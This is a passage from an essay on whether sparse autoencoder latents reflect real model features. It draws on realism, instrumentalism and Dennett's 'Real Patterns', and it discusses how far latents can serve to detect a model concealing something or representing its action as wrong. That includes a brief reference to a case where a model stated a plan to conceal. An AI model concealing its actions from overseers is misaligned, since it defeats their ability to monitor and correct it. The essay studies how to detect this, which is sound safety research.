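How much this matters depends partly on what one thinks a latent is supposed to be. A realist about features thinks there are facts about which variables a model computes with, regardless of how people look for them. On this view, an SAE can be right or wrong about those variables, and the five findings are evidence that SAEs are often wrong. A realist doesn't have to believe in a canonical list of units, since a model could have some definite units and also regions with no preferred division.

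An instrumentalist treats latents as tools for prediction and control and sees no need to ask whether they match anything in the model. Leask and colleagues' advice to try several dictionary sizes for each task fits this attitude, as does Paulo and Belrose's description of SAEs as "pragmatically useful".

Instrumentalism is easily compatible with seed-dependence and splitting, because two different tools can both work. But if a guilt latent is only a tool, its firing doesn't by itself mean that the model represented its action as wrong, though it can help to find transcripts worth reading. If the latent doesn't fire, that also means little unless someone has measured how often it misses.

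People who defend latents as causal handles can accept that a latent isn't a canonical unit and still point out that changing it changes what the model does. Removing the nine latents ruined performance on one task, which is good evidence for this. However, SAEs with largely random directions also did well on one causal editing test, so a latent can work as a handle even if training didn't discover its direction.

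Hoang and colleagues cite one study that found latents unreliable for steering and often worse than simpler methods. They also cite Arad and colleagues, who suggest that the choice of latents matters because some mainly track patterns in the input while others have an understandable effect on the output. The causal-handle position therefore seems defensible for latents that researchers have tested in the setting where they plan to use them, but it doesn't justify trusting a latent because of its label.

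In the essay "Real Patterns" (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if there is a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every item, even if the description is imperfect. Beliefs are real in this sense because attributing them to people makes people's behaviour far easier to predict. Dennett also accepted that two different patterns could fit the same behaviour about equally well, with no deeper fact making one of them the true one.

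SAEs provide shorter descriptions of activations. At 8 bits per number, one of GPT-2's 768-number activations takes 6,144 bits. Describing it with 40 latents from a dictionary of 98,304 takes 1,000 bits, because each latent needs 17 bits to identify it and 8 to record its strength. The shorter description omits the reconstruction error, but Dennett's view allows for imperfect patterns. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds could then both describe real patterns, and seed-dependence would not be an objection to either.

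SAEs find readable latents even in networks with random weights, so compressing activations isn't enough to reveal anything about cognition. To support a claim about what a model knows or intends, a latent should help predict what the model will do.

One could test this by giving forecasters the first part of a transcript, with and without the latent's readings, and asking whether the model will go on to conceal something. If the readings improved the forecasts on new transcripts, "the model is concealing something" would be more than a label for a direction. Anthropic's case studies don't include such a comparison. In the database case, the readings might have added very little because the model had already stated its plan.
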